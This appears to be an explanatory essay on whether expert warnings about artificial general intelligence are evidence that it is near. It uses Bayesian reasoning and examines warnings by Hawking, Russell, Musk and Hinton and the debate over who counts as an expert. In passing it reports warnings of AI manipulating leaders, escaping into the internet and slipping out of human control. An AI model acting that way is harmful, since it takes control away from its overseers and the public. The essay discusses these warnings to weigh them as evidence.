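# Expert warnings as evidence that a dangerous technology is near, and who counts as an expert on AGI

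## What a warning says about when a technology will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. The blog Wait But Why (2015) defined it as a machine at least as intellectually capable as a human "across the board", while AI scientists surveyed in the same period were given a lower standard, a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Scientists, company heads and public figures have warned for years that AGI could cause grave harm, and people who hear these warnings often conclude that it must be close. Whether a warning supports that conclusion depends on what the person giving it claimed, and on how often people give such warnings about technologies that stay far off.

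In April 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a much-discussed warning, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), in the Huffington Post. It began with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine intelligence, which was opening that weekend. Nearly the same text ran in The Independent, a British newspaper, on 1 May as *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014).

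The four wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. They could imagine machines that outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. They argued that such machines are possible because no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They also cited Irving Good's 1965 point that a machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design.

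The four said much less about dates. They listed self-driving cars, a computer's win at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri, and expected all of these to look small beside what "the coming decades" would bring, but they gave no year or probability. They came closest to a date in a comparison with aliens. If a superior civilisation sent the message "We'll arrive in a few decades," humanity would hardly reply that the aliens should call when they get here and that the lights will be on. The four thought the world was treating AI more or less this way.

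The alien comparison is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't show when AGI will arrive. The aliens' message is good evidence of their arrival date because they know their own travel plans. In 2014, nobody had comparable knowledge about AGI. A reader who concludes that four eminent scientists predicted AGI in the 2040s has mistaken the premise of an analogy for a prediction.

Readers of an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk took up the article within days, and they argued mostly about the signatures. One reader was startled to see Russell's name. The physicists, he thought, were well outside their area and deserved little weight, but Russell was a respected researcher writing about exactly his own subject. Another reader thought better of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that the article had mentioned, simply because Russell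 had signed. That drew a sharp reply. If you don't find MIRI's arguments convincing, the critic asked, how can one outlier who adds no argument change your mind? The critic would have given up most of his scepticism if a significant share of experts had agreed with MIRI, even with no new arguments from them. A single expert was not enough, and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook with Russell, did not seem too worried. (Whether AI researchers in general shared the worry became a dispute of its own, to which Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* contributed a list of names.)

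So two questions were already on the table in 2014. Does a warning show that the technology is near? And whose warning should count?

A specialist is someone who works in the technical field that the warning concerns. General reputation is standing, earned in another field or as a public figure, that leads people to listen. According to the notes on the contributors in The Independent, Hawking had worked on quantum gravity, Wilczek had a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force, Tegmark was a physics professor, and Russell taught computer science at Berkeley. Only Russell was a specialist, but the press mostly led with someone else. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our ‘Worst Mistake In History’* opens with "the world's most famous physicist" and mentions Russell a paragraph later, as one of three people writing with him. When Bill Gates and Elon Musk spoke up too, a writer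 in Scientific American remarked that it was one thing for an easily spooked public to mistrust AI, but another for Gates, Hawking and Musk to do so. Warnings that rest on general reputation show that clever and successful people are worried, but not whether they know anything about the machines that the reader doesn't.

### Four claims in one warning

A warning is a public statement that a technology could cause grave harm, with or without a date. People who give one may be claiming any of four things, and listeners tend to hear all of them at once:

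- The technology is feasible: people could build it at some time.
- It would be dangerous.
- It is imminent: people will probably build it within a stated number of years (five, unless a source gives another figure).
- Preparation must start now.

The argument about particles and physical law supports only the claim that AGI is feasible. Tegmark made this distinction in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work on AI and algorithmic news selection*. He said that once you accept that a person is a blob of quarks that happens to process information well, of course a better arrangement is possible, and the question becomes how long it will take people to find it. Specialists can be confident that a technology is possible without knowing when it will arrive. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two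 mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that respondents to the survey of top-cited AI scientists strongly expected human-level AI at some point this century but thought it very difficult to say when.

Danger is just as silent about dates, since it is a claim about what would happen if somebody built the thing.

The call to prepare now is the part of a warning that listeners most easily misread, because it depends on both how far away the technology is and how long preparation will take. Suppose AGI will arrive in thirty years and working out how to control it will also take thirty years. Then the work has to begin today, even though AGI is decades away. If the work would take only ten years, it could wait another twenty. Russell makes this point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) with the example of an asteroid found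 to be on course to hit the Earth in 2069, fifty years later. Work on a defence would start at once rather than in 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to develop.

Russell was answering Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, who had compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng thought superhuman AI was too far away to justify alarm. Someone who hears a warning and infers that the technology is near shares his assumption that sensible people only raise the alarm about things that are close. If Russell is right about preparation, that assumption is false, and neither inference holds.

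Some people who gave warnings in these years said outright that they did not mean AGI was near. The clearest case is Muehlhauser, who wanted more research immediately but wrote that this was not because he thought human-level AI was likely within two decades. He expected it later than AI scientists tended to, but he wanted research to start early because he thought making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does.

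Hawking gave a similar answer when asked directly. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reproduced questions from the public with Hawking's replies. A recent graduate in AI, who saw nothing close to a machine that could threaten humanity, asked whether Hawking was talking about current breakthroughs or about early preparation for something in the distant future. "The latter," Hawking replied. He said that AI researchers had no consensus on how long human-level AI would take, and that people should not trust anyone who claimed to know for sure that it would, or would not, come in their lifetime. He added that it might take decades to work out how to make such a machine beneficial, so research should begin now and not the night before somebody switches it on. By then, Hawking and his three co-authors on the 2014 article had also signed an open letter on research priorities for AI,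 as the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015* (2015) noted. Another questioner quoted Hawking a sentence from that letter, which recommends more research on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial but gives no date.

None of this proves that preparation had to start in 2014. The argument also assumes that useful work was possible that early, which one of the forum's readers denied. He thought nobody had any idea how to build a dangerous machine of this sort, so research on making one friendly was purely aspirational and further from reality than research on stopping ageing. Russell's asteroid analogy doesn't resolve this objection, since engineers know roughly what an asteroid is and what would deflect it. Muehlhauser partly conceded the point, saying that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research. But this dispute is about whether early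 work is useful, and a person can take either side of it and still think AGI is forty years away.

### From a warning to a probability

A warning doesn't imply that a technology is near, but it may still be evidence that it is, just as smoke is evidence of fire without implying it. It helps to use numbers when judging how much a warning should change someone's view.

The quantity that matters is the likelihood ratio: how probable the warning is if the technology is near, divided by how probable it is if the technology is far. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

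odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone thinks, before hearing any warning, that a technology has a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Call it "near" if it will arrive in that time and "far" if it will arrive later or never. The odds that it is near are the chance that it is near compared with the chance that it is far, which is 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Suppose also that if the technology were near, there would be a 90% chance of famous scientists speaking up. How much their warning should change the person's estimate then depends on how likely they would be to speak up if the technology were far. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

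| Chance of a warning if near | Chance of a warning if far | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1 to 6 | about 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Counting cases shows why the rule works. If 100 of 1,000 technologies like this one arrive within five years, scientists in the middle row warn about 90 of those 100 and 540 of the other 900. That makes 630 warnings, of which 90, or one in seven, are about a technology that is near. In the bottom row, scientists also warn about 90 of the 100 but only 90 of the other 900, so half of their 180 warnings are about a technology that is near.

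The first column is the same in every row, since a near technology would very probably set off a warning in each case. That alone is not evidence that the technology is near. People who say "of course they are warning us, it's almost here" have usually thought about only this column. The second column is harder to fill in because it depends on how much alarm there would have been if the technology were still decades away, which nobody can observe. The ratio can also fall below 1. If researchers went quiet as they got close, to keep their work secret, a public warning would be a small reason to think the technology was far away. A ratio of 0.5 would lower the 10% to about 5%.

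Nobody has measured the ratio for the 2014 article, but one can compare two versions of that April, one with AGI four years away and one with AGI forty years away. The film opens in both. Hawking, who by his own account was calling for early preparation, has the same reason to write in both. Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute to study such dangers, and the article named it as one of four institutes doing serious research on them. Three of the article's four authors were also advisers to another of those institutes, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*. People this committed to a cause are sincere, and they will speak up whether the danger is four years off or forty. All of this keeps the ratio close to 1.

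On the other hand, the article cites rapid progress and unprecedented investment. If AI research had stalled, there would have been less to cite and perhaps less urge to write it. But someone who had seen AGI nearly working probably wouldn't have written "a few decades". For the claim that AGI would arrive within five years, the article supports a likelihood ratio of at most about 1, or slightly above.

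The same article was stronger evidence for other claims. A computer scientist who thought the whole subject was nonsense would probably not have signed it, so Russell's signature was a fair reason to take the danger more seriously, perhaps with a likelihood ratio of 3 or 4 for somebody who knew nothing else about the field. The forum reader who was startled by Russell's name was responding to real evidence, and would have been mistaken only if he had applied the same ratio to the date of AGI's arrival.

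Russell later came closer to giving a date. He told The Daily Telegraph, in *Will AI rule the world*, that at least half a dozen significant steps remained before anybody could build superintelligent machines, though the change might come overnight, and that he knew "some serious, prominent researchers who say we only have five years". He gave no year of his own. The five-year estimate came from people he didn't name, so his expertise is a reason to believe that they are serious and prominent, but little reason to believe that they are right. A listener would want to know how those researchers arrived at the figure, and how many equally prominent ones would have said fifty. In a field this large, somebody serious may well be saying five years at almost any time, and if so, the second column of the table is nearly as high as the first.

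## The view that warnings are evidence that the technology is near

On this view, a warning can be evidence that AGI is near even if it contains no argument about dates, as long as informed people warn more often when the research is going well. Researchers see results before the public does, and they are better at telling a real advance from an impressive demonstration. If some of them speak up only when the results alarm them, a warning is more likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is then above 1, and listeners should raise their estimates of the probability that AGI is near, even if they have heard no technical reasons.

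People often treat an expert's alarm as evidence of danger, and they are usually right to. A patient who sees the radiologist look at a scan, stop chatting and pick up the phone has evidence that something is wrong before anyone explains it. Most people who hear about AGI can't judge the research papers, just as the patient can't read the scan, so much of their evidence is who is worried and when those people started to worry.

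Warnings can be evidence that a technology is near even if they are only slightly more likely when it is near than when it is far off. The philosopher Mizrahi considers arguments from expert opinion weak, because studies of expert performance show that a claim is not significantly more likely to be true when an expert makes it. That would be a good reason not to rely much on one warning, but even weak evidence should move an estimate a little. The view fails only if informed people would have been just as likely to warn if the technology were forty years away.

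### What a speaker's word is worth

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, set out how a speaker's reliability enters Bayes' rule. Suppose somebody reports that AGI is near, and the listener isn't sure how reliable this person is. The chance of hearing the report if AGI really is near has two parts:

P(report if near) = P(report if near, from a reliable speaker) × P(speaker is reliable) + P(report if near, from an unreliable speaker) × P(speaker is unreliable)

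The other term in the likelihood ratio is the same sum, calculated for a world in which AGI is far. Doubts about the speaker move the ratio towards 1. They also limit how large it can get, so a partly reliable speaker can change a listener's belief only so much, however strong the evidence the speaker claims to have.

Ordinary people seem to reason roughly like this. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues, one of them about whether a new drug was safe. The evidence was either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and the person citing it had read about it in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced the listener in the dialogue should be. Both the evidence and the source affected the ratings, which were especially high when strong evidence came from a reliable source. When a warning comes without an argument,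 the listener can judge it only by its source.

Reliability has two components, expertise and trustworthiness, and a person can have one without the other. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) uses a carpenter to explain them. Expertise is the capacity to give accurate information, which the carpenter has about wood but not about neurosurgery. Trustworthiness is the intention to give accurate information, which a carpenter may lack if he has surplus wood to sell and praises it even though it is the wrong sort.

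To estimate both, Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, asked 252 American voters how likely various kinds of politician would be to support a policy if it was good, and if it was bad. The first two columns of figures below are their average answers. The other two are calculated from these, and the last shows what a 10% belief that AGI is near would become if the same figures held for people who say it is near.

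| Speaker | Supports it if good | Supports it if bad | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy expert | 80% | 23% | 3.6 | 28% |
| Trustworthy non-expert | 58% | 42% | 1.4 | 13% |
| Untrustworthy expert | 35% | 60% | 0.6 | 6% |
| Untrustworthy non-expert | 18% | 71% | 0.25 | 3% |

In practice, listeners are unsure whether a speaker is honest and whether the speaker is an expert, so they have to average over the four rows. Someone who is 90% sure of each gets a ratio of about 2.6. The ratio falls to 1.3 if confidence in the speaker's expertise drops to 10%, or if confidence in expertise stays at 90% and confidence in honesty drops to 50%. Warnings from an honest amateur and from a specialist of doubtful honesty can therefore be equally weak evidence.

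These figures describe what voters believe about politicians, and nobody has checked them against how often politicians back good policies. They did predict voters' average reactions well. When voters were told that a real candidate supported an unnamed policy, they thought it 65% likely to be good, on average, if the candidate was Bernie Sanders and 31% if it was Donald Trump. Across all the candidates, the model accounted for 82% of the variation in these averages, but less than half of the variation in individual voters' answers. The bottom two rows probably don't carry over to AI. Their ratios are below 1 because voters expect a dishonest politician to favour bad policies. A publicity-seeker who would warn about AI whatever the facts has a ratio of exactly 1, so listeners should ignore his warning rather than believe the opposite.

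A surprising warning can reasonably leave a listener both more worried and less confident in the person who gave it. Madsen and colleagues use a simple model in which a reliable speaker always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random, with even odds. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 10% chance of being near and is 60% confident that the speaker is reliable. After hearing "it's near", the listener should raise the chance that AGI is near to about 31% and lower their confidence in the speaker to about 23%.

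### Musk's private warning

In November 2014, Elon Musk gave a warning about AI that rested almost entirely on what he had seen and other people hadn't. It appeared on the website Edge, as a comment under a piece on AI featuring the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest text. Musk wrote that progress in AGI was "incredibly fast", and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind", an AI company in which he had invested, had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". He added that he was normally very much in favour of technology, that he had raised the issue only in recent months, and that he was not crying wolf about something he didn't understand.

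The comment soon disappeared from the site. Bednar reported that Musk's representatives confirmed it was genuine, but said he had emailed it to Edge's founder, John Brockman, and had not meant it for publication. This suggests he was sincere, since he had less reason to perform in a private email than on a stage. The press was less careful with the wording than Musk had been. Business Insider's headline was "ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years".

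If Musk was right about what he had seen, his comment was the kind of evidence that the view needs. He can visit DeepMind and his listeners can't, so they can learn some of what he learned there from his alarm. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, debated whether to believe him in a long thread, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*. One asked whether his estimate reflected new data, something happening at DeepMind that was more worrying than what people knew from other sources. The reply cited Neural Turing Machines and DeepMind's continued work on deep reinforcement learning. Both were interesting, but they were already known outside DeepMind, since a forum reader could name them.

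Others doubted that access amounted to expertise. One wrote that AI was not Musk's field, and that watching demonstrations or chatting with chief executives didn't make him an expert. A reader with a technical background in AI saw massive hurdles that nobody would clear in five or ten years. Another wondered how Musk would have reacted to Eurisko, a program that won the American championship of a strategy game in 1981 and 1982. Anyone with private access to Eurisko could have been shaken by it, yet AGI was not five years away in 1981. Insiders see astonishing things even when the technology is far off, so their astonishment is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

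One reader also showed the surprise effect, lowering his opinion of the source because the claim seemed unlikely. He suspected that a crank had sent the comment in Musk's name, partly because "10 years at most" struck him as too stupidly overconfident for the real Musk to have written.

One participant thought Musk was "not that off the mark" on dates but ridiculed his fears, calling the dangers pseudo-scientific. He was working on AGI himself and believed his own group could reach better-than-human performance by 2018, then about four years away. At least in his case, expecting AGI soon did not lead to a warning.

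Musk's five years ran out in November 2019 and his ten in November 2024. If he meant AGI, he was wrong on both dates. He implied as much in 2022, when he told Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, five years after his original outer limit. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to bet on the new date. To win, he would have needed an AI system that passed three of five tests, among them explaining the characters' motives in a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Musk had not replied when they wrote. His silence is only slight evidence about what he believed, because, as someone had argued on LessWrong in 2014, a dollar matters so little to Musk that a bet hardly tests his sincerity.

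On the looser reading, Musk meant only "something seriously dangerous", which need not involve AGI. A LessWrong reader listed events that would then make the prediction true, such as bots eliminating a tenth of all jobs and causing massive unrest, or software that beats humans at captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. Nothing like the unrest had happened by 2019 or by 2024, and another reader pointed out that breaking captchas was already cheap in 2014 and had caused no crisis. Because one could keep adding candidates until something fitted, this reading makes the prediction hard to falsify and therefore nearly worthless as evidence of a date. It also fits the text badly, since Musk had said he was not referring to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and went on to write about "digital superintelligences" escaping into the internet.

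A single miss doesn't refute the view that warnings are evidence. A listener who began at 10% and gave Musk's warning a generous likelihood ratio of 4 would have reached about 31%, and so would still have expected him to be wrong. The comment is more useful as a lesson about competence. Musk was probably sincere and had unusual access, but neither enabled him to predict a date from what he saw at DeepMind.

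### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. In May 2023 he left Google and began to warn publicly that AI might escape human control. He also said he had been wrong about when machines would become smarter than people. "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away," he said in an interview quoted by The Decoder. At an event in Cambridge, he said he had "suddenly changed" his mind a few months earlier, according to the New Statesman. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* gives his new estimate as 5 to 20 years.

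Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* contrasted him with Musk, who had "spent years harping" on the subject. Someone who warns every year is almost as likely to warn this year if the technology is far (perhaps 90%) as if it is near (perhaps 95%), so the warning is weak evidence. But someone who has thought for decades that AGI is distant might have a 2% chance of switching sides in a given year if it is far and a 10% chance if it is near, because a technology that is near produces more results that change minds. The switch is then five times as likely if AGI is near, and it raises a 10% estimate that AGI is near to about 36%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact size. People change their minds in response to something, whereas a long-held opinion rests on old evidence that listeners have had years to take into account.

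AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported that the new large language models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4, had made Hinton realise how smart machines could get. He compared AI with what it had been five years earlier and projected the same difference forwards. Fortune (2023) reported a second reason for his warning, which was that AI systems learn faster than people and can share copies of what they know with one another almost instantly, making them "a new and better form of intelligence".

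Only the first of these reasons helps much in estimating when AGI will arrive. Digital minds could copy knowledge to each other before GPT-4, and could do so even if AGI were fifty years off, so this ability is mainly a reason to think that AGI would be powerful. GPT-4 was evidence about timing, but it was a public product, so someone who had already used it and adjusted their own estimate should not adjust it again by the full amount because Hinton had used it too. Hinton, who understood neural networks unusually well, added his judgement that GPT-4 was a real advance and not just a good demonstration. That judgement is useful evidence, though weaker than private knowledge would be.

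His change of mind also counts a little against him as a forecaster. A person who moves from 30–50 years to 5–20 within months has made at least one estimate that was badly off, and it could be the later one. The public is also more likely to hear about estimates that get shorter, because a famous scientist who becomes alarmed makes the front page of the New York Times, while one who adds fifteen years to an estimate probably doesn't.

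By his own account, Musk had also changed his mind. He wrote in 2014 that he had never raised the issue until recent months, which by this reasoning should have made his warning more informative than most. The LessWrong post noted that he had been mentioning *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines that surpass people. If the book alarmed him, it could have done so just as easily if AGI were forty years away. If DeepMind's results alarmed him, his change of mind was evidence about the date, but he misread the results. A listener therefore needs to know what caused a change of mind before deciding how much it counts as evidence.

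### Warnings at low probabilities

All of this assumes that people warn because they think the technology is near. They may have a perfectly good reason to warn when they think it almost certainly isn't. Suppose that a sensible person speaks up whenever the probability of a harm multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of speaking. Rearranged, the rule is:

warn if probability > cost of speaking ÷ size of harm

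The person warns at any probability above 10% if the harm would be 10 times as bad as the downside of speaking, and at any probability above 0.1% if it would be 1,000 times as bad. The threshold for human extinction is far lower, so almost anyone who thinks AGI is possible and dangerous should already be warning about it.

This lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose researchers would give AGI a 60% chance of arriving within five years if it were near, and a 2% chance if it were far, since they can never quite rule it out. Assume for simplicity that AGI would certainly cause the harm if it arrived. If their threshold for warning is 10%, they warn only when AGI is near, so the warning is very strong evidence. If the threshold is 0.1%, they warn in both cases and the ratio is 1. The researchers are equally honest and well informed at either threshold; the second is lower only because the harm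 is larger. So the greater the catastrophe, the weaker a warning alone is as evidence of when it would happen. Similarly, a medicine leaflet may list a fatal reaction that affects one patient in ten thousand, but readers don't conclude that they will probably have it.

Hinton has warned of an AI apocalypse that he thought probably wouldn't happen within thirty years. HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years* reported that he put the chance at "around 10 to 20%" over that period. If he believed those numbers, he was still right to speak. Spread evenly over the thirty years (which he did not suggest), that chance comes to roughly 2% to 3% for the first five.

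But people don't follow the rule very closely, which makes the view partly defensible. When Hinton believed that smarter-than-human machines were 30 to 50 years away, he could hardly have been 99.9% sure that they wouldn't come within five, so under the rule he should already have been warning people. His front-page warning came only in 2023, so his real threshold was probably much higher than 0.1%, perhaps because most people find it hard to act on small probabilities and a scientist who predicts disaster risks looking foolish. The higher the threshold, the more we can learn from a new warning. But Hinton changed his mind at about the same time about how soon the machines would come and how formidable they would be, and either change could have led him to speak out.

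A warning that gives a date is much easier to interpret, because listeners don't have to infer a probability from the mere fact that somebody spoke. Someone who thinks there is a 0.1% chance of AGI within ten years can honestly say "we should prepare", as Hawking did, but can't honestly say "10 years at most". Musk's claim was informative for this reason, and its precision also made it possible to find out that he was wrong. A warning that comes only after a new result is also better evidence than a standing one, because it shows that the speaker was waiting for something, and listeners can examine the result themselves.

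Even a dated warning can mislead if readers see only the near end of its range. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reported Hinton's view that AGI could be as little as a few years away, which is the near end of an estimate. In an April 2025 interview covered by PPC Land, he had given a range of 4 to 19 years for superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, and said that AI had developed "even faster than I thought". PPC Land called this a significant acceleration, although a range of 5 to 20 years becomes 4 to 19 after one year, with the same calendar dates. His remark in the same interview that there was "a good chance it'll be here in 10 years or less" was more of a change. A listener who fully believed him would have expected superintelligence at some point between 2029 and 2044, and nearly all of that range is more than five years after the interview.

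## The view that only specialists' warnings count

Many replies to the famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 focused on who gave them. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, complained in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) about alarm from high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* reports that he told an audience at MIT in July 2017 that such people "don't work in artificial intelligence themselves", and that those who do "know how hard it is to get anything to work at product level". In El Cronista's *Elon Musk vende humo según el mayor experto en inteligencia artificial*, he names Hawking, Musk and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had written a book on the subject.

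Brooks's remark about products contains a good argument. A specialist has watched promising results come to nothing and knows what was missing each time, so a specialist's alarm can reflect the state of the research, while an outsider's mostly reflects the news. If a physicist can't tell whether the field is four or forty years from AGI, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that AGI is near, however brilliant, honest or famous he is.

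The looser view that outsiders' warnings count for less than specialists' is hard to deny. The American voters in Madsen's survey seemed to agree, since their answers implied a likelihood ratio of 3.6 for an honest expert and 1.4 for an honest non-expert. The strict view is that outsiders' warnings count for nothing, which requires their ratio to be exactly 1.

### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent in one field but passes judgement in another where they are not. His first example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested the claim and didn't find the effects, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness. Manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign.

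Ballantyne argues that an expert needs enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably, and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Winning a Nobel Prize in chemistry doesn't guarantee that someone has either in medicine. Trespassing is harder to notice when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields, which Ballantyne calls a hybridized question. What killed the dinosaurs is one example, since palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all work on it, and when AGI will arrive is surely another.

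Ballantyne argues that people who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident, unless they have a defence. He examines three defences, each of which can be applied to a physicist who says that AGI is near.

The physicist might say that AI researchers have no relevant evidence or skills, which is how most people justify ignoring astrologers. This is somewhat plausible, because Brooks himself called the time scale of AI "a completely open question". But if AI researchers know nothing about the date, it doesn't follow that the physicist knows anything about it, so although he may be entitled to ignore them, he still has no reason to say that AGI is near.

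A physicist might argue that physics settles the matter. He has a decent case on whether AGI is feasible, since that argument rests on physical law, but physical law can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The physicists who signed the 2014 article with Russell were therefore qualified to judge one of its claims but not others.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to rely most often on the defence that their skills carry over. Psychologists call this transfer and have studied it for more than a century, with discouraging results. In one early experiment, repeated in 1941, boys shot at a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light needed fewer shots when the target's depth changed, but the two tasks were nearly identical. In another experiment, people who had solved a medical puzzle failed to solve a military one with the same structure. People also apply skills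 where they don't belong. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number, and one boy explained that he only had to add.

None of these people was an eminent physicist, and another of Ballantyne's examples is more favourable to outsiders. A psychologist gave conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution to specialists in American history, other historians and high-school students. The specialists did best, but the other historians still beat the students. A physicist can probably read an AI paper better than most people can, so his opinion deserves a ratio a little above 1. Ballantyne writes that if a classical pianist claims to play jazz like Oscar Peterson, we should ask to hear him play. The physicist has no record of good judgement in AI, so it is hard to say how far above 1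 his ratio should be.

Ballantyne's view is less demanding than the strict view. He wants trespassers to lower their confidence, but he doesn't object to them investigating questions outside their field. He also lets them make conditional claims, so a physicist can say that if AI researchers find the right design, no law of nature will stop it from working.

His argument also applies to the specialists. If the date of AGI is a hybridized question, an AI researcher who gives one, or who says not to worry, is probably trespassing on at least economics and chip-making. Brooks isn't a psychologist, but his essay relies partly on what a machine would have to understand about human motives to be evil. The economist Noah Smith, replying to Ballantyne in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, and there is no agreed answer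 for AGI.

### Choosing between a physicist and a roboticist

Ballantyne's advice is for experts. A layperson who hears two of them disagree has a different problem, since he can't judge the subject himself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that he could use:

1. the arguments that each expert gives
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people able to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
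4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Hawking and Brooks are a good test of this view because in 2014 they disagreed about how soon AI might be dangerous. The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) quotes Hawking's warning that AI "could be a big danger in the not-too-distant future". Brooks thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years.

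Goldman doesn't expect laypeople to get far with the arguments themselves, because they can't check most of the premises. They can sometimes see which expert keeps answering the other's points, though a well-coached speaker may only seem to. Hawking's main argument, as reported in Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015), was that machines could redesign themselves far faster than biological evolution works. This is about what would happen once such machines existed. Brooks's arguments were about how long they would take to build. Deep learning, which uses neural networks, could label a picture of a cat without any grasp of what a cat is. Researchers had made little progress in decades on connecting a machine's symbols to the world. Winged aircraft had existed for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the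 time. A layperson couldn't tell whether Brooks was right about deep learning, but could see that only he had addressed the date. (His point about cats has aged badly. Chatbots built with deep learning can now explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, although one can still argue about whether they know it in his sense.)

Other AI researchers seemed to agree with Brooks that there is little to fear. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, quoted a Brown University computer scientist who called a world destroyed by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued in the essay on The Dragon's Tales that people wrongly equate intelligence with autonomy, as if a smart computer would automatically acquire its own goals. But Brooks was an outlier among his colleagues in thinking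 that AGI is centuries away. The researchers who answered a 2014 survey cited by Slate Star Codex gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, on average.

Credentials clearly favour Brooks, since Hawking had earned his in a different subject.

Judged by their interests, Hawking is a more credible source than Brooks. Brooks was the founder, chairman and chief technology officer of a robotics company, so he had a commercial reason to want a calm public, while Hawking wasn't selling anything. As evidence that interests can bias conclusions, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks laypeople will find it harder to detect a bias that a whole field shares, and AI researchers may have had one. Popular Science's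 *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) listed the possible loss of investors and students among the harms of doom-laden claims. A listener should therefore discount some of the reassurance from Brooks's colleagues, too.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence, because laypeople can check them afterwards. Only an expert can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Laypeople therefore have good reason to trust someone who keeps getting such predictions right, even if they don't understand the method. Nobody could have that sort of record on the arrival of AGI. Brooks himself cited a report on 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found no difference between those of experts and non-experts. Although he said in the same essay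 that malevolent AI was centuries away, he concluded from the report that "no one knows, they just guess".

Goldman's five kinds of evidence therefore give a layperson some reason to prefer Brooks's view on whether AGI was imminent in 2014, but almost no reason to accept his estimate that it was "centuries" away.

### Counting the researchers

The view also relies on a factual claim about what specialists think. In 2015 the press often assumed they weren't worried. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) said that genuine AI researchers were "not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, now or in the future".

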